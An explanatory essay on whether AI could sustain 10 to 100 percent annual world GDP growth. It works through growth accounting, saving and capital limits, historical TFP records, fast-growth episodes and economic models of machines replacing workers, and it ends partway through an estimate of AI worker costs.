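# Whether AI could sustain annual global GDP growth of 10 to 100 percent

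## Growth rates and how growth is accounted for

Economic growth is the increase in what an economy produces from one year to the next. Growth in world output averaged a little under 3 percent a year in the twentieth century, and growth in output per person in the richest countries averaged about 2 percent. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to raise growth to 10, 30 or even 100 percent a year, because machines able to do most human work could multiply faster than human workers can. Many economists doubt these figures, including some who expect AI itself to advance very fast, so the dispute is as much about how economies grow as about what AI will be able to do.

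Economic growth is usually measured by changes in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Final goods exclude whatever firms use up in making something else, so GDP counts a loaf of bread but not the flour that went into it. The economic historians Bolt and van Zanden describe three ways to calculate GDP. Statisticians can add up incomes (wages, rents, profits and interest), spending on final goods, or the value that each industry adds to the materials it buys. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes, and gross world product is real GDP for the whole world. GDP includes investment as well as consumption, so an economy that devoted its output to data centres and robots could record fast growth well before households had much more to consume.

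### The predictions

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) compare three very different growth predictions. The lowest, 10 to 15 percent a year, comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei put the figure at 10 to 20 percent and ruled out 300 percent. Computing capacity is roughly tripling each year, but he concluded that its growth must eventually slow to the pace of the economy that pays for it. He also worried that growth might reach 50 percent around Silicon Valley and barely change elsewhere. World growth is an average weighted by output, so if the fast region produced a tenth of world output and everywhere else stayed at 3 percent, the world would grow by about 8 percent in the first year.

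Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that much faster growth was possible in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to automate AI research first and other work soon after, until robot factories build more robot factories. Growth could then reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Two doublings in a year would be 300 percent growth, the rate that Amodei rejects. Aschenbrenner accepts that regulation and people's preference for human nannies would slow overall GDP growth.

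The third prediction comes from Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s in a post that Elon Musk endorsed. The phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling would take. Moll and Imas take it to mean growth of 100 percent a year, but a single doubling over a decade requires only 7.2 percent a year. Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that Douglas also said AI's productive capacity could equal a second world GDP by the early 2030s if investment in computing keeps growing fast. That would be one doubling in five or six years, or 12 to 15 percent a year. *AI 2040*, the sequel to the scenario *AI 2027*, is a clearer example of the 100 percent claim. Real GDP in that scenario grows by 50 percent in 2032 and then by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, according to the newsletter issue *FP! Week In Review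 #41*, whose writer finds the economics absurd.

Writers on the subject often use the term "explosive growth" but define it differently. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses it for growth in gross world product above 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, keep the 30 percent threshold but measure growth from the highest output of any earlier year. This excludes recoveries, since an economy that shrinks by a quarter and then returns to its earlier output grows by 33 percent. Other economists call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whatever the level.

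Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others set a lower threshold for a bet in August 2026. In their *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the side expecting fast growth wins if, in any quarter before the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year earlier. Only human beings count as persons. Measuring GDP per person excludes growth that comes only from a larger population, so total output must grow by somewhat more than 15 percent if the US population keeps growing.

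### What the rates mean over ten years

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become enormous differences in the result.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years | 1.3 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

After a decade, an economy growing 100 percent a year would be nearly 400 times as large as one that started at the same size and grew 10 percent a year. An argument that makes 10 percent growth believable may therefore give almost no support to 100 percent.

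Moll and Imas suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years, and then working out the annual growth rate this implies. A doubling of incomes in that time implies growth of only 4.7 percent a year, though the forecast may seem bold to the person making it. Becoming ten times as rich in 15 years takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate makes people a hundred times as rich.

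Growth would not jump to its new rate immediately, and Moll and Imas point out that a slow start means growth must be faster later to reach the same output. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling output by year 15 requires annual growth of 6.1 percent over the remaining ten years, and a tenfold rise requires almost 25 percent.

The exercise is useful for showing that 5 percent is not a small number. It is weaker as evidence about what will happen, because people judge which levels are plausible by the growth they have lived through. The OECD history *GDP per capita since 1820* (2014) estimates that world output per person rose about tenfold between 1820 and 2010, which few people in 1820 would have thought likely. That rise took 190 years at an average of 1.2 percent a year, and would take 15 years at 16.6 percent.

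### World growth since 1700

For most of history, world output hardly grew. The article *Eureka all day long* (2025) gives average growth of 0.1 percent a year over the seventeen centuries before 1700 and 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820. The rate reached 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and averaged 2.8 percent in the twentieth.

These figures are for total output, and population growth accounts for a good part of the increase. *Growth, Illusions and Realities*, a set of lecture notes on Thomas Piketty's figures, divides the growth before 1700 into 0.06 percent a year for population and 0.02 percent for output per person. Population growth of about 0.5 percent a year between 1750 and 1850 also accounts for nearly all of the first acceleration. *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, says the world economy began to accelerate only after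 1820 because its data track output per person, although total output was already growing faster in the century before. In the twentieth century, population rose from about 1.8 billion to 6 billion, or 1.2 percent a year, which leaves roughly 1.6 percent a year for output per person. Davidson finds that output per person in the United States, which economists usually take as the technological frontier, has grown at a steady 2 percent or so a year for 150 years.

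US growth since 1870 appears to have a natural pace that even electricity and the computer did not change. Over the past ten thousand years, however, growth has sped up. Davidson notes that world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Simply extending that pattern gives 30 percent growth within a few decades, but Davidson does not do this because the feedback between population and ideas that explains the earlier acceleration broke down around 1880.

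Doubling times show a similar pattern. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took, including about 200 years for the doubling that ended in 1765, 40 years for the one that ended in 1900, and 15 years for the one that ended in 1975. The 15-year doubling was the shortest, and the next took 20 years. At 30 percent annual growth, output would double in about 2.6 years, almost six times as fast as the record.

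Aschenbrenner reproduces a table by the economist Robin Hanson that divides history into growth modes, with the economy doubling every 230,000 years under hunting, 860 under farming, 58 under early commerce and science, and 15 under industry. The switch to farming shortened the doubling time about 270-fold, the switch to commerce 15-fold, and the switch to industry only fourfold. Another fourfold cut would mean growth of about 20 percent a year. But three switches are very few to generalise from, and the factors vary so widely that the table can support almost any estimate of the next speedup.

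The early figures are also poor. Bolt and van Zanden grade historical GDP estimates from 1 (high quality) to 4 (a range of proxies), and for 1820 they grade no region of the world better than 3. This uncertainty affects ratios between growth rates most. If growth in some ancient period was 0.1 percent rather than 0.03, a later rate of 3 percent is a thirtyfold increase instead of a hundredfold one. Measuring the change in percentage points avoids this problem and makes the acceleration look less dramatic, since the long-run growth rate of the world economy has risen by about three points over all of recorded history. This history is good evidence that growth rates can change permanently, but we can infer very little from it about how large the next change might be.

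### Splitting growth into its sources

Economists reason about such shifts with a production function, a formula that turns the inputs of an economy into its output. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard one, with their value of 0.7 for the exponent on labour:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is real output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is the amount of labour. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent, because the same workers have to operate twice as many machines. Some models also determine the amounts of the inputs, for instance by turning a fraction of output into new capital. Economists call such inputs endogenous. They call an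 input exogenous if its path is set outside the model, for instance if the number of workers comes from a population forecast.

In a competitive market, the exponents also equal the shares of income that go to labour and capital. Firms hire until the last worker adds to output just what that worker costs in wages. With this function, total wages then come to 70 percent of all income (the labour share), and the owners of capital receive the other 30 percent (the capital share). Economists can estimate these shares from national accounts, and they have long treated the labour share as roughly constant in industrial countries.

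Growth accounting follows from the function in one step. Taking logarithms of both sides and looking at the change over time gives:

output growth = TFP growth + (capital share × capital growth) + (labour share × labour growth)

Suppose that output grows by 3 percent in a year, the capital stock also by 3 percent, and the workforce by 1 percent. Capital contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 percentage points and labour 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they measure everything else and subtract. They usually interpret the remainder as technology, though it also includes better management and any errors in measuring the other terms.

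With ordinary percentages, the equation is accurate when growth is around 3 percent but inaccurate at the much higher rates considered here. If capital grows tenfold, or by 900 percent, while labour and TFP stay constant, the equation predicts that output will grow by 0.3 × 900 = 270 percent. Under the production function, output is multiplied by 10^0.3, so it almost exactly doubles, which is growth of only about 100 percent. Logarithmic growth rates, defined as the natural logarithm of the ratio of this year's value to last year's, remove this error. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the equation holds exactly for changes of any size, as long as the shares stay fixed.

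Converting annual growth rates to logarithmic rates makes little difference when growth is low, since 3 percent becomes 2.96. But 10 percent becomes 9.5, 30 percent becomes 26.2 and 100 percent becomes 69.3. For world output to double in a year, TFP growth and the weighted growth of capital and labour must add up to 69.3 percent, compared with about 3 percent today.

### How easily machines replace workers

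The fixed shares depend on an assumption about how easily machines can replace workers. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of machines to workers when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines and output stays the same.

When every bus needs a driver, a bus company cannot replace drivers with more buses, even if wages rise, so the elasticity of substitution between drivers and buses is close to zero. With self-driving buses, the company could replace drivers with vehicles almost at will, and the elasticity would be very high. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are called gross complements, and those with an elasticity above 1 are called gross substitutes.

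The production function above has an elasticity of substitution of 1. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 10 percent more machines per worker, and labour's share of income stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, they would use about 20 percent more and labour's share would fall, while with an elasticity of one half, they would use about 5 percent more and labour's share would rise. The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 therefore describe economies in which machines have replaced workers in some tasks and helped them in others. These weights may not hold if a technology makes machines much better replacements for workers.

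### Level effects and lasting growth

A change in technology can raise the growth rate permanently, or it can have a level effect, a one-time rise in output that adds to growth only while it is happening. As an example of a level effect, Aschenbrenner describes a country that raises its science spending from 1 to 20 percent of GDP. The country would grow much faster for decades, but diminishing returns would eventually bring growth back to the old rate.

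A one-time increase in the level of GDP can look like sustained growth if it is spread over many years. Suppose AI eventually makes the world economy ten times as large as it would otherwise have been, and growth then returns to 3 percent. If the gain arrives over ten years, growth during that decade is about 30 percent a year. If it takes fifty years, growth is about 8 percent a year, which is too slow to count as explosive by the usual definitions.

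The one-time gain needed to account for a decade of growth depends heavily on the predicted growth rate. Compared with an economy growing at 3 percent a year, one growing at 10 percent would have only about twice the output after ten years. At 30 percent it would have about ten times the output, and at 100 percent more than 700 times.

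## The argument that only technology could raise growth this far

Growth accounting leads to a simple argument against growth of 10 percent a year or more:

1. Labour can grow only through a larger population, a larger share of people in work, or longer hours.
2. Capital can grow only as fast as people save, and each addition raises output by less than the one before.
3. TFP growth must therefore supply the rest.
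4. TFP at the technological frontier has never grown nearly that fast.

The third step is arithmetic, because TFP growth is by definition the growth that labour and capital don't explain. The other steps are claims about the world, and people who expect a great deal from AI can accept them. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, predicts a sharp acceleration in science. But it treats technology and institutions as the limit on output per person, because extra machines and workers bring diminishing returns, and its author finds it hard to imagine growth of 30 percent lasting.

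### How fast labour can grow

Population growth is slow and getting slower. It peaked at just over 2 percent a year in 1963 (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026), and the United Nations projects 0.83 percent for 2026 and 0.5 percent by 2046 (StatisticsTimes, *World population*, 2026). If labour's share of income is 0.6, even a return to the 1963 peak would add only 1.2 percentage points to output growth.

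People could also work more. If more people took jobs and those with jobs worked longer weeks, so that hours worked per person rose by half over ten years, labour would grow by an extra 4 percent a year and output by an extra 2.4 percent, but only for those ten years. Hours have a ceiling, so working more would raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

Recent figures are far below that. The Conference Board, a US business research organisation, reports in its *Total Economy Database Summary Tables & Charts* (2025) that total hours worked worldwide grew by 1.3 percent in 2024, and forecasts growth of 1.0 percent for 2025. Better education and skills also added 0.2 percentage points to world output growth in 2024. McLaughlin (2026), in *Economic Outlook*, expects ageing populations to reduce labour's contribution to growth further, especially in rich countries. Although she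 expects AI to help raise TFP growth, she predicts that the world economy will grow more slowly over the next 15 years than in past decades.

*Explosive Growth from AI*, a paper from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow with the economy. A richer world can build more factories, but since about 1880 higher incomes have coincided with smaller families, so it does not produce more workers.

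### How fast capital can grow

New capital comes from the part of output that people do not consume. A country can borrow abroad to invest more than it saves, but the world as a whole cannot. Gross investment, which includes the replacement of worn-out machines and buildings, was 26.4 percent of world output in 2020, according to World Bank data in IndexMundi's *World*.

The capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, is about 3 in rich economies. If that ratio holds for the world, investing 26.4 percent of output adds 8.8 percent to the capital stock each year. If 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, capital grows by 3.8 percent a year. With a capital share of 0.4, that contributes about 1.5 percentage points to annual output growth.

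More saving would speed this up, but only to a limited extent. China invested 40.6 percent of its GDP in 2024 and the United States 21.8 percent, according to Factshot's *How much of the economy goes to investment?*. If the whole world invested at China's rate, capital would at first grow by 8.5 percent a year, which would add 1.9 percentage points to output growth. If people consumed nothing, capital would grow by 28 percent a year and contribute 11 points to output growth.

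Even these gains would fade because capital has diminishing returns. Doubling the capital stock while labour and TFP stay the same raises output by 32 percent. Investment, as a constant fraction of output, also rises by 32 percent, but twice as much capital wears out each year. Replacing worn-out capital takes up a growing share of savings until nothing is left for expansion. Under the standard production function, permanently doubling the saving rate eventually makes output 59 percent higher than it would have been. Spread over 20 years, that is an extra 2.3 percent a year, after which growth returns to its old rate.

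The standard function may even overstate how much extra capital can raise output. Its elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, and *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economic models of advanced AI, puts today's elasticity at 1 or below. If the elasticity were 0.5 and capital's share of income started at 0.4, an unlimited supply of machines would raise output by only two thirds, because the machines would still need people to work with them.

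### The TFP growth and saving required

The table below is an illustrative calculation, with a capital share of 0.4 and labour growing by 1 percent a year. TFP growth is in logarithmic points.

| Output growth per year | Logarithmic rate | TFP growth needed if capital grows 4% | TFP growth needed if capital keeps pace with output | Saving needed for capital to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 7 | 5 | 44% of output |
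| 30% | 26.2 | 24 | 15 | 94% of output |
| 100% | 69.3 | 67 | 41 | 223% of output |

If capital grows by 4 percent, the inputs contribute 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 points. TFP has to supply the rest, which is nearly all of the growth at the two higher rates.

Capital growth of 4 percent may seem too low, since an economy growing by 30 percent a year would have far more output to invest. If capital grows as fast as output, it supplies 40 percent of output growth. Labour supplies another 0.6 points, so TFP growth must equal 0.6 × (output growth − 1). A capital share of 0.3 instead of 0.4 would raise the required TFP growth from 5, 15 and 41 points to 6, 18 and 48.

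For capital to grow as fast as output, investment must cover that growth and also replace the 5 percent of capital that wears out each year. If capital is worth three years of output, the saving rate in percent must be 3 × (output growth + 5). When output grows by 3 percent a year, the required rate is 24 percent, close to what the world actually invests.

At 10 percent growth, the world would have to invest a slightly larger share of its income than China does. That would be a large sacrifice, though people could make it. At 30 percent growth, consumption would have to fall from about 74 percent of output to 6 percent, and people would wait more than nine years to regain their original standard of living. At 100 percent growth, the required investment would be more than twice world output, which is impossible.

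Two of the assumptions probably understate the saving required. The formula treats new capital as useful the moment people pay for it. If each year's machines started work only in the following year, the required saving rates would rise from 44, 94 and 223 percent to 45, 105 and 315 percent, and 30 percent growth would be impossible too. The formula also assumes that less than 10 percent of capital wears out each year, but computer chips lose their value much faster than buildings. At 10 percent a year, the original rates would rise to 59, 109 and 238 percent.

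None of this rules out 30 or 100 percent growth if the capital-output ratio can fall. Suppose TFP somehow rises fast enough for output to grow 30 percent a year, while people keep investing 26.4 percent of output. At first, output grows faster than capital. Each year's investment then becomes larger relative to the existing capital stock, so capital growth speeds up until it matches output growth, at a capital-output ratio of about 0.84. The required TFP growth would fall from 24 percentage points at the start to about 16 after ten years.

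In that economy, a million dollars' worth of capital would support 1.2 million dollars of output a year, compared with about 330,000 today. For output to double every year with the same saving rate, that much capital would have to support 2.8 million. Whether machines could become so productive depends on their replication time, the time a set of machines takes to produce output worth as much as itself.

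So the saving calculation is a weaker objection than it first appears. It shows that the world could not reach these growth rates by adding more of today's capital, and that total factor productivity would have to grow fastest at the beginning.

### How fast TFP has grown

The Conference Board splits growth into contributions from labour, capital and TFP, using logarithmic rates. In the table, labour includes improvements in skills, and some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

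| Economy and period | Output growth | Labour | Capital | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2024 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| United States, 2024 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| China, 2000–2007 | 10.0 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| China, 2011–2019 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| China, 2024 | 4.9 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

In the row for the world, capital contributed almost three times as much as TFP. This does not contradict the argument, because growth accounting does not identify causes. When TFP rises, output rises, and people who save the same fraction of a larger output buy more machines. Growth accounting attributes the growth from those machines to capital, although nobody could have paid for them without the rise in TFP.

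Trammell and Korinek use a long-run formula that corrects for this. If capital is the only input that can accumulate, output growth eventually equals TFP growth divided by one minus the capital share. With a share of 0.4, each point of TFP growth leads to about 1.7 points of output growth. The world's TFP growth of 0.7 percent in 2024 would support output growth of about 1.2 percent a year. The rest of that year's output growth came from a larger and more skilled workforce and from capital growing faster than output, which cannot continue forever.

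US output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. If capital kept pace with output over that time, the same formula implies that TFP grew by about 1.2 percent a year. Growth of 10 percent would require TFP to grow roughly four times as fast, growth of 30 percent about 13 times as fast, and growth of 100 percent about 34 times as fast.

Recent measurements are lower still. According to the Conference Board, US TFP grew by 0.6 points a year from 2000 to 2007 and by 0.1 points a year from 2011 to 2019. Its highest annual growth since 2020 was 2.1 points in 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic. At the 2000 to 2007 rate, the United States would need 40 years to gain the 24 points that a first year of 30 percent growth would require.

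TFP may not grow by a steady percentage. The economist Thomas Philippon found that it rises by roughly the same absolute amount each year, and the Foundation for American Innovation relies on his work. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1 each year, it grows by 1 percent at first but by only half a percent once it reaches 200. Philippon found that the yearly gain in the United States changed size only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. The foundation expects AI to make the yearly gain larger. Percentage growth would then jump and gradually slow again. Sustaining TFP growth of 7 percent a year would require the yearly gain to double every ten years.

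TFP is only a remainder, but the foundation offers evidence that it measures something real. It points out that migrants from poor countries to the United States immediately close more than 40 percent of the wage gap with Americans. Their skills are the same as before, so the technology and institutions around them must account for much of the difference. But the foundation also quotes the economist David Deming, who observes that estimates of the share of differences between countries explained by schooling and skills have ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

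The historical record is good evidence that ordinary inventions, even ones as important as electricity, do not raise TFP growth to 7 percent a year, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could itself do research. An economist in 1750 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 2 percent annual growth in output per person, because growth had averaged about 0.02 percent over the preceding seventeen centuries. That prediction would have held for more than a century, until output per person in the United States began to grow at about 2 percent a year.

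### The fastest growth on record

Some countries have grown by 10 percent or more a year, and a few have grown much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as a precedent for sustained growth of about 10 percent and for single years near 15 percent. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the peak growth rates of twentieth-century East Asian economies at about 12 percent.

The Foundation for American Innovation answers that China started from a much lower base, and compares growth from a high base to a car accelerating from 60 to 600 miles an hour in four seconds. The comparison is misleading because a growth rate is already relative to the starting point, so growth of 10 percent adds a tenth to an economy's output whether it is rich or poor.

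A low base matters because poor countries can copy richer ones. China could buy machines that other countries had already developed, learn from foreign firms, and move workers from farms to factories. Even in 2024, its output per hour worked was only 22 percent of the American level, according to the Conference Board. Growth slowed in countries that came closer to that level. In South Korea, annual growth in output per hour fell from 4.8 percent between 2000 and 2007 to 2.8 percent between 2011 and 2019, and in Taiwan it fell from 4.0 to 1.9 percent. The United States cannot grow this way because it has no richer country to copy.

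Most of China's growth also came from investment. Between 2000 and 2007, capital contributed 7.2 of the 10 points of growth and TFP only 2.1. Crediting TFP with the investment it made possible, using the long-run formula, raises its contribution to about 3.5 points. Capital's contribution had fallen by about half, to 3.5 points, by 2024, although China still invests about 40 percent of its output, which is consistent with diminishing returns. The exact split is uncertain, and The Conference Board's *Total Economy Database 2025* (2025) includes both a series for China based on official data and an alternative by the economist Harry Wu.

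East Asia might still be a useful guide to one kind of AI boom. Suppose AI produced a large stock of new inventions within a few years. Every country, including the United States, would then be far behind what was technically possible, much as China was in 1990. China's experience suggests that an economy investing 40 percent of its output can grow by about 10 percent a year as it adopts known techniques. That makes 10 percent growth more plausible but doesn't support 30 percent. The world as a whole has never grown by 10 percent a year, and its output grew by only 4.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2007, when China was growing fastest.

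Oil and gas discoveries have produced higher rates. Guyana began pumping offshore oil at the end of 2019, and its real GDP grew by more than 60 percent in 2022 and more than 40 percent in 2024. Foreign companies supplied most of the equipment and expertise, and Guyana has fewer than a million people. It produces roughly 0.02 percent of world output, so growth of 40 percent there adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth.

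These booms also end, and the world as a whole cannot get rich from oil exports because it has no outside buyers. In Azerbaijan, where oil exports surged in the 2000s, output per worker grew by 14.1 percent a year between 2000 and 2007, but by only 0.3 percent a year between 2011 and 2019, according to the Conference Board. TFP growth fell from 7.6 points a year to minus 6.1. Standard growth accounting has no separate entry for an oilfield, so much of the extra output appears as TFP even though no technology has improved.

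War has pushed annual growth above 10 percent even in a frontier economy. US real GDP grew by about 17 to 19 percent in each of the years 1941, 1942 and 1943. The country was still recovering from the Depression when mobilisation began, and about 15 percent of the workforce was unemployed in 1940. Idle factories and workers went into production, many people took paid jobs for the first time, and the government bought whatever weapons industry could make. By 1944 unemployment was close to 1 percent and little spare capacity remained. Output fell by more than a tenth in 1946. The mobilisation showed that a large, rich economy can reorganise very quickly when a single buyer knows what it wants, but most of the gain was a one-time rise in the level of output rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate.

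Most of the remaining extremes are recoveries from disaster. In the Conference Board's country data, only Libya's TFP figure for 2021, at 25.4 points, reaches the 24 points that 30 percent growth would initially require. It followed a fall of 33.2 points the year before. Armenia averaged 10.2 points a year between 2000 and 2007, as it rebuilt after the Soviet collapse.

None of these cases shows a frontier economy sustaining rapid growth through new technology. That supports the claim that total factor productivity has never grown fast enough, although none of these countries had machines that could replace most of its workers.

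### The assumption behind the argument

The calculation treats machines and workers as different inputs and keeps their weights at 0.4 and 0.6, however capable the machines become. Slow population growth limits economic growth only because people must do the work that labour represents in the formula.

Automation can change the weights on capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti include automation in their growth accounting and define it as switching a task from labour to capital. The switch happens once capital becomes productive enough relative to workers. If this happened across most of the economy, a larger share of income would go to the owners of capital, and the supply of workers would matter less. Saving would then have a much larger effect on output, because new machines would no longer need new workers to operate them.

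Moll and Imas accept this, although they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They point out that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, because replacing labour with capital can remove both diminishing returns and the shortage of workers. Past income shares are no guide to whether AI will do this, because they come from economies in which people still did the essential work.

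## Labour: what changes when machines can replace workers

Slow population growth limits the supply of labour. Machines that can do human work would remove this limit, since an economy can use its output to build more of them. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call such machines artificial labour. They do the work of labour, but people can own them and build more of them, as with capital.

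### Why extra machines need workers today

Extra machines add less and less to output today because the number of workers does not grow with them. Trammell and Korinek explain that this scarcity of workers makes it most profitable to invent things that raise each worker's output. Such technology has improved by about 2 percent a year in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution, and the stock of machines has roughly kept pace.

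AI had not changed this by 2025. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed several tests of whether machines were starting to replace workers across the economy, including whether growth was speeding up and whether computers' share of the capital stock was rising steeply. Trammell and Korinek updated the tests and found that neither was happening.

### If machines could do all the work

The simplest way to see what would change is to assume that machines and workers are perfect substitutes:

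Y = AK + BL

B is what one worker produces in a year. A now stands for the yearly output of one unit of capital working without people, rather than total factor productivity. Trammell and Korinek describe it as how many machines a machine can build per year. If A is 0.5, a million dollars' worth of machines produces half a million dollars of output a year, so the machines have a replication time of two years.

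In this economy one more unit of capital always adds A to output, however many machines there already are, because it needs no worker to operate it. Capital no longer has diminishing returns. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by sY − δK. As machines multiply, they produce nearly everything, so Y gets close to AK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and eventually of output:

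growth = sA − δ

Neither the number of workers nor technological progress appears in the formula. Saving alone can sustain growth forever, which is impossible under the standard production function.

Labour's share of income, BL / (AK + BL), falls towards zero. If workers start with 60 percent of income and machines' output grows by 30 percent a year, the workers' share falls to about 10 percent after ten years. Their wages do not fall, because each worker still produces B. Total output grows by 12 percent in the first year, because machines start with only 40 percent of it, and by an average of 20 percent a year over the decade.

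But perfect substitution does not guarantee fast growth. A is also the yearly return on a machine before subtracting wear. Capital now earns about 40 percent of output and is worth about three years of output, so its return is about 13 percent. At that return, investing 26.4 percent of output, as the world does, would add 3.5 percent to the capital stock each year, less than the 5 percent that wears out. Machines would have to become much more productive or much cheaper to sustain the growth rates in the table.

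| Output growth per year | A needed | Replication time | Multiple of today's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 22 months | 4 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 10 months | 9 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 4 months | 21 |

If A keeps rising, so does the growth rate, which is one sense of "explosive growth". Doubling A from 0.55 to 1.1 would raise growth from 10 to 27 percent a year, and doubling it again would raise growth to about 70 percent. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to raise A because, once workers are no longer scarce, improving machines becomes more worthwhile.

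Machines need not be perfect substitutes for workers. With any elasticity of substitution above 1, the return on capital falls as machines accumulate but eventually levels off, possibly at a low rate. With an elasticity of 2, today's 13 percent return would fall towards 5 percent, and machines would need to improve two and a half times as much as the table shows. Workers would do better than if machines were perfect substitutes, because abundant machines would make them somewhat more productive and raise their wages.

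Continued automation also requires enough saving as wages shrink relative to output. Edhan and Hellman point out that automation could undermine itself if it cut workers' savings before the owners of machines saved enough to make up the loss. They define "breakaway" as the point at which saving out of the income from capital and artificial labour can pay for all further automation. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly on income from capital currently save a larger share of their income than wage earners do, which is a reason to think that saving would hold up.

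### When robots become worth building

Engineers might know how to build a machine that can do any job long before anyone wants to buy one. Trammell and Korinek develop an idea of Robin Hanson's in which investors choose between equipment, which helps workers, and robots, which replace them. A robot earns the wage of the worker it replaces. As equipment accumulates and technology improves, wages rise but the return on equipment does not, so even a robot whose price never falls eventually becomes the better investment. This happens when

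capital per worker > price of a robot × α / (1 − α)

where α is the capital share and the price is for enough robot to do one person's work.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the labour force at 165 million, or about $424,000 of capital per worker. With a capital share of 0.3, a robot that could fully replace an average American worker would already be worth building for less than about $1 million, if it lasted as long as other capital and cost nothing to run. That break-even price rises with capital per worker, which grows by about 2 percent a year, so a $4 million robot would become worthwhile in about 70 years. Full automation could therefore happen without a breakthrough in costs, if such machines are possible.

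In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), growth speeds up mainly because computers get cheaper. Computers first take the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage. Wages rise at this stage because each job done well makes the others more valuable. Later, computers do most jobs, and wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, the continuously compounded growth rate rises from 4.3 to 45 percent a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If jobs that only humans can do earn 5 percent of output, doubling takes 27 months.

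Hanson chose cautious assumptions, including diminishing returns even when all inputs increase together. As a result, the acceleration in his model depends entirely on computers getting cheaper. If their prices stopped falling, growth in the model would return to about 4.3 percent, even with machines doing all the work.

Machines might also replace workers only in making other machines. Robots would then build robots and factories while people still provided care, meals and haircuts. Trammell and Korinek work through a special case in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in producing consumer goods is exactly 1. Consumption then grows at the capital share times the growth rate of capital. With a share of 0.4, a machine stock growing by 30 percent a year would raise consumption by about 11 percent a year, and a stock that doubled every year would raise it by about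 32 percent. Workers would keep the same share of income from consumer goods. If the elasticity were below 1, consumption would grow only as fast as technology made workers more productive. Trammell and Korinek found little sign of such a boom in the supply chains for robots and computers.

### How cheap an AI worker must be

A robot worth building at $1 million would still be far too expensive for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap an AI worker must be, using the standard production function with a weight of 0.7 on labour and no technological progress. Labour now includes AI systems, each able to do one person's work at a cost of c dollars. People save a fraction s of output and spend it on AI workers and ordinary capital. The economy grows fastest when 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers, and growth then reaches 30 percent a year if

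c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent, the ceiling is about $15,000 per AI worker. The same method gives roughly $75,000 for 10 percent growth and less than $5,000 for 100 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the actual cost by assuming that software could match the efficiency of the human brain. They take the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. At the hardware prices they use, that much computing costs about $15,000, just low enough for 30 percent growth.

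That figure is the cost of one year of computing, but the formula requires the price of hardware that keeps running. They price an Nvidia H100 chip at $30,000, which implies about $19,000 of hardware per simulated brain, plus about the same amount for three years of electricity. But chips can run day and night, so one simulated brain could work the hours of about four full-time employees. Allowing for these costs and the longer hours, $15,000 per worker looks somewhat too high, if the estimate for the brain is right.

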